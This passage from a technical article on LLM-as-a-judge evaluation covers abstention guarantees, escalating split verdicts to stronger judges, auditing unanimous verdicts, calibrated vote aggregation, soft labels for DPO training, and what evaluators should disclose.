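In this invented example, the developer keeps the last threshold that passed. An observed rate of 9% is below the limit, but it is too uncertain to show that the true rate is also below the limit.

With a limit of α and an allowed failure rate of δ, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled pairs,

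P(judge agrees with the human majority | judge accepts the pair) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee applies to the average over accepted pairs, so any particular verdict may be much less reliable. It covers only agreement with people, who may themselves be wrong, and it doesn't apply to rejected pairs. As with *SCOPE*, the labelled pairs have to come from the same source as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on responses from models that were missing from the labelled set, and it still met its targets in over 90% of trials. That is reassuring for new models, but they didn't test a change in the kinds of questions users ask.

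### What the guarantee costs

Coverage is the share of pairs that the system accepts. On a summarisation dataset with a 90% agreement target, coverage was 55.7%, and the system left the remaining pairs unjudged. The table gives results for Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people 77.8% of the time. Costs are relative to one ordinary GPT-4 call per pair.

| Target agreement | Simulated annotators | Coverage | Relative cost |
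|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| 85% | 1 | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| 85% | 5 | 63.2% | 2.85 |

The procedure costs much less than GPT-4 when it uses one simulated annotator, but nearly three times as much when it uses five. The four extra calls raised coverage by only 2.3 points, so a developer would usually do better to start with one. These costs exclude the 500 human labels and any human review of rejected pairs.

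People can settle many of the pairs on which the judges abstain, so abstaining doesn't mean that a pair has no right answer. When Jung and colleagues collected several human votes per pair, the average majority was 82% on rejected pairs, compared with 90% on accepted ones.

### Later tests of escalation

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure with open-weight judges on four datasets. The target was 85% agreement and the allowed failure rate was again 10%, so the procedure should have succeeded in at least 90% of trials. The table shows how often it succeeded with one sequence of three judges, and how often it did with a small neural network trained to estimate confidence.

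| Dataset | Simulated annotators | Trained confidence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 46.9% | 51.6% |

With another sequence of judges, simulated annotators never succeeded in more than 74% of trials. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that higher confidence means a lower chance of disagreement, which didn't always hold in their data.

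That explanation may be incomplete. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, so a badly ordered confidence score should mainly reduce coverage if the labelled and test pairs are random draws from the same source. Chance variation in the test pairs could explain a modest shortfall, but it is unlikely to explain a success rate of 47%. The implementation may also have differed. Until someone explains the result, a developer should check the promised agreement on a fresh labelled sample instead of relying on the proof.

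*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version with current models. The decision model Jev first judged each pair in both orders, and pairs with an average confidence below 0.9 went to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new pairs, the system escalated 31.5% and was right 93.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra alone was right 92.5% of the time, and the system cost 41% as much.

Most of those pairs came from RewardBench, where Jev is nearly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra. On JudgeBench, the system escalated 65% of pairs, saved a third of the cost and was slightly less accurate than GPT-6 Astra (92.2% versus 93.0%). The threshold also has to suit the data. The researchers used 96 labelled pairs to choose a threshold for a different stronger judge. With that threshold, the system lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench because only 32 of the 96 pairs came from that benchmark.

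Li and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold using a lower confidence bound on the system's accuracy relative to the stronger judge, calculated from about 100 labelled pairs for each type of task. This reduced the chance of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to under 1%. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new collections, the system matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. The result is good for reliability, but it suggests that escalation may save little on difficult tasks.

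Other researchers have extended the idea beyond choosing between two judges. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among several responses by first finding a shortlist that probably contains the one people prefer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web before it abstains. When a split is over a checkable fact, it makes sense to search before paying for human review.

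### Auditing unanimous verdicts

Escalating only the split verdicts leaves every error in the unanimous ones uncorrected. In the earlier example of a judge that kept making the same mistakes, if people settled all 26 splits correctly, accuracy would rise from 80% to 88%. The remaining 12 errors would all be on unanimous pairs.

A judge makes confident errors more often on pairs that involve one of its weaknesses. Li and colleagues examined Jev's verdicts on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, its verdict was wrong 1.5% of the time if the better answer was written more elaborately, and 7.9% of the time if the worse answer was. A system that escalates only uncertain verdicts would accept all of these errors. A second judge catches some such errors, but judges often make the same mistakes.

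The remedy is to have people label a random sample of unanimous pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, used a similar design with two judges, which scored 3,000 single responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 sampled from the cases where the judges agreed, and weighted the two groups by their frequency, so each sampled agreement counted as about 11 cases.

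The published figures imply that the researcher rejected about 6% of the verdicts on which both judges agreed. Agreement was so common that checking only the disagreements would have missed roughly 60% of the errors made by DeepSeek, the better judge. The study compared two models and relied on one person's labels, but the same sampling method works for unanimous and split verdicts from a single judge.

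The audit needs enough pairs to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If 100 unanimous verdicts contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. If 200 contain 10 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 9%. A developer who finds a common cause of the errors, such as a preference for elaborate answers, should look for more pairs of that type but estimate the error rate from the random sample alone.

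### Aggregating the whole vote

A majority vote treats 5 to 4 and 9 to 0 as the same verdict, and handles ties badly. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, use all three counts instead. They run a reasoning judge several times, with half the runs in each order, and summarise the votes as

s = ½ ln((n_A + 1) / (n_B + 1)) and t = ln((n_tie + 1) / (N + 1)).

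Here s measures how strongly the votes favour A, and t rises with the share of ties. A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties turns these into probabilities:

P(A) = e^u / Z, P(B) = e^−u / Z, P(tie) = e^h / Z,

where u = βs, h = η + γt, and Z makes the three probabilities add up to 1. The developer estimates β, η and γ from a small set of pairs with reference labels. If a judge rarely calls ties but many pairs in the labelled set are tied, the fitted model can treat a narrow vote as a tie.

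The method then chooses the verdict with the lowest expected error, counting a reversed winner as an error of 2 and mistaking a win for a tie, or the reverse, as an error of 1. Suppose the probabilities are 45% for A, 20% for a tie and 35% for B. The expected error is 0.9 for A, 0.8 for a tie and 1.1 for B, so the method chooses a tie even though A is the most likely answer.

The table compares its accuracy with a majority vote over 12 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two tasks compare translations, and the others come from RewardBench 2.

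| Task | Majority vote | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 46.7% | 51.6% |
| Chinese to English | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Factuality | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Focus | 62.6% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 63.5% | 72.3% |
| Precise instructions | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| Safety | 63.0% | 72.3% |
| Ties | 84.2% | 91.8% |

The gains range from 4.9 to 14.2 points, and two other judge models also improved. On Chinese-to-English translation, the method predicted the majority judgment of the other human raters better than seven of eight individual raters did. Most of the benefit came within 12 runs. Majority voting sometimes got worse with more runs, falling on factuality from 45.0% with 4 runs to 42.4% with 12.

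Part of the method's advantage over majority voting comes from using labels, which majority voting doesn't do. The RewardBench ties are also somewhat artificial, because Dadkhahi and colleagues made them by pairing two accepted or two rejected responses, and two rejected responses can still differ in quality. The method should help less when real ties are rare or the developer only needs a winner.

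Fitting the parameters takes little labelled data, because accuracy levels off after about 100 pairs. But the developer has to refit them after changing the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's tie rate ranged from 12.4% to 37.6% across three similar wordings. Parameters fitted on one task also didn't always work on another.

### Split verdicts as training data

A developer who trains a model on the judge's preferences can discard the splits, label each with its majority winner, or use the vote share as a soft label. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists averaging repeated verdicts as one way to get soft labels from a judge. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie, whether from a judge or a human, as half a vote for each side. Under that rule, 5 votes for A, 1 for B and 4 ties become a label of 0.7 for A.

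The choice affects what the model learns. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) gives a version for soft labels, with the loss

−[q log σ(βM) + (1 − q) log σ(−βM)],

where q is the probability that the chosen response is better, σ is the logistic function, β sets the scale, and M measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen response and away from the other. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when σ(βM) = q.

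| Label | q | Best value of βM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 vote share | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 to 4 vote share | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 9 to 1 vote share | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Majority winner | 1 | No finite value |

Training on the majority label from a 6 to 4 split keeps pushing the model towards A as if A were certainly better. A soft label of 0.6, the share of votes for A, trains it towards only a slight preference. Even a 10 to 0 vote doesn't justify complete certainty, and adding one vote to each side would reduce its soft label from 1 to 0.92.

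The evidence favours keeping at least some close pairs, although much of it is indirect. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that soft labels made from multiple annotators' answers have improved predictions in several settings. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found that choosing training pairs by their difficulty for the model produced better results than choosing them by margin. This result counts against automatically discarding hard examples, but it doesn't show that split pairs are especially valuable, because a pair can be difficult for that model even when the judge is unanimous.

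If the vote shares are calibrated, training on soft labels gives a model appropriate uncertainty. If 8 to 2 majorities are right only 70% of the time in a labelled sample, the label should be 0.7 rather than 0.8. A label of 0.5 suits a near-tie, because the model has no reason to prefer either response.

The same 0.5 can be misleading if it averages incompatible preferences. Suppose half of a chatbot's users strongly prefer the reply that names Sam, and half strongly prefer the one that doesn't. Two equally good replies would get the same soft label, so the model can't learn from the label that either reply would disappoint half the users.

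If the prompt can specify which reading is wanted, such as a short summary or a complete one, the developer should create a training pair for each reading, with its own winner. If a policy ranks the conflicting values, the label should follow the policy. Otherwise, it is better to keep the individual human votes, which can be used by a reward model that predicts a distribution. It is best to discard pairs whose split verdict was caused by position bias.

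### What to disclose

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the judgements and to see how much the result depends on the splits:

- the exact judge model, the dates of the runs, the temperature and reasoning settings, and the full instruction, including whether it allowed ties;
- the number of runs in each order, and any rule for stopping early;
- the number of unanimous, split and tied pairs, and how often the order of the responses changed the winner;
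- the method for counting splits, with the win rate under half credit and the bounds alongside any result that excludes them;
- the accuracy of unanimous and split verdicts on a labelled sample, with its size, how the developer chose it, and how often the human raters agreed;
- for escalation, the threshold, the labelled data behind it, the coverage, and what happened to the pairs that no judge accepted;
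- for training data, the share of pairs that the developer discarded, relabelled or gave a soft label.

The main result of comparing X and Y could read: "X won 50 pairs, Y won 30, and 20 remained unresolved after ten runs, five in each order. X's win rate is 60% if each unresolved pair counts as half a win, and between 50% and 70% depending on how those pairs are settled. Two raters checked a random 40 of the 80 resolved pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and disagreed with the judge on 3."
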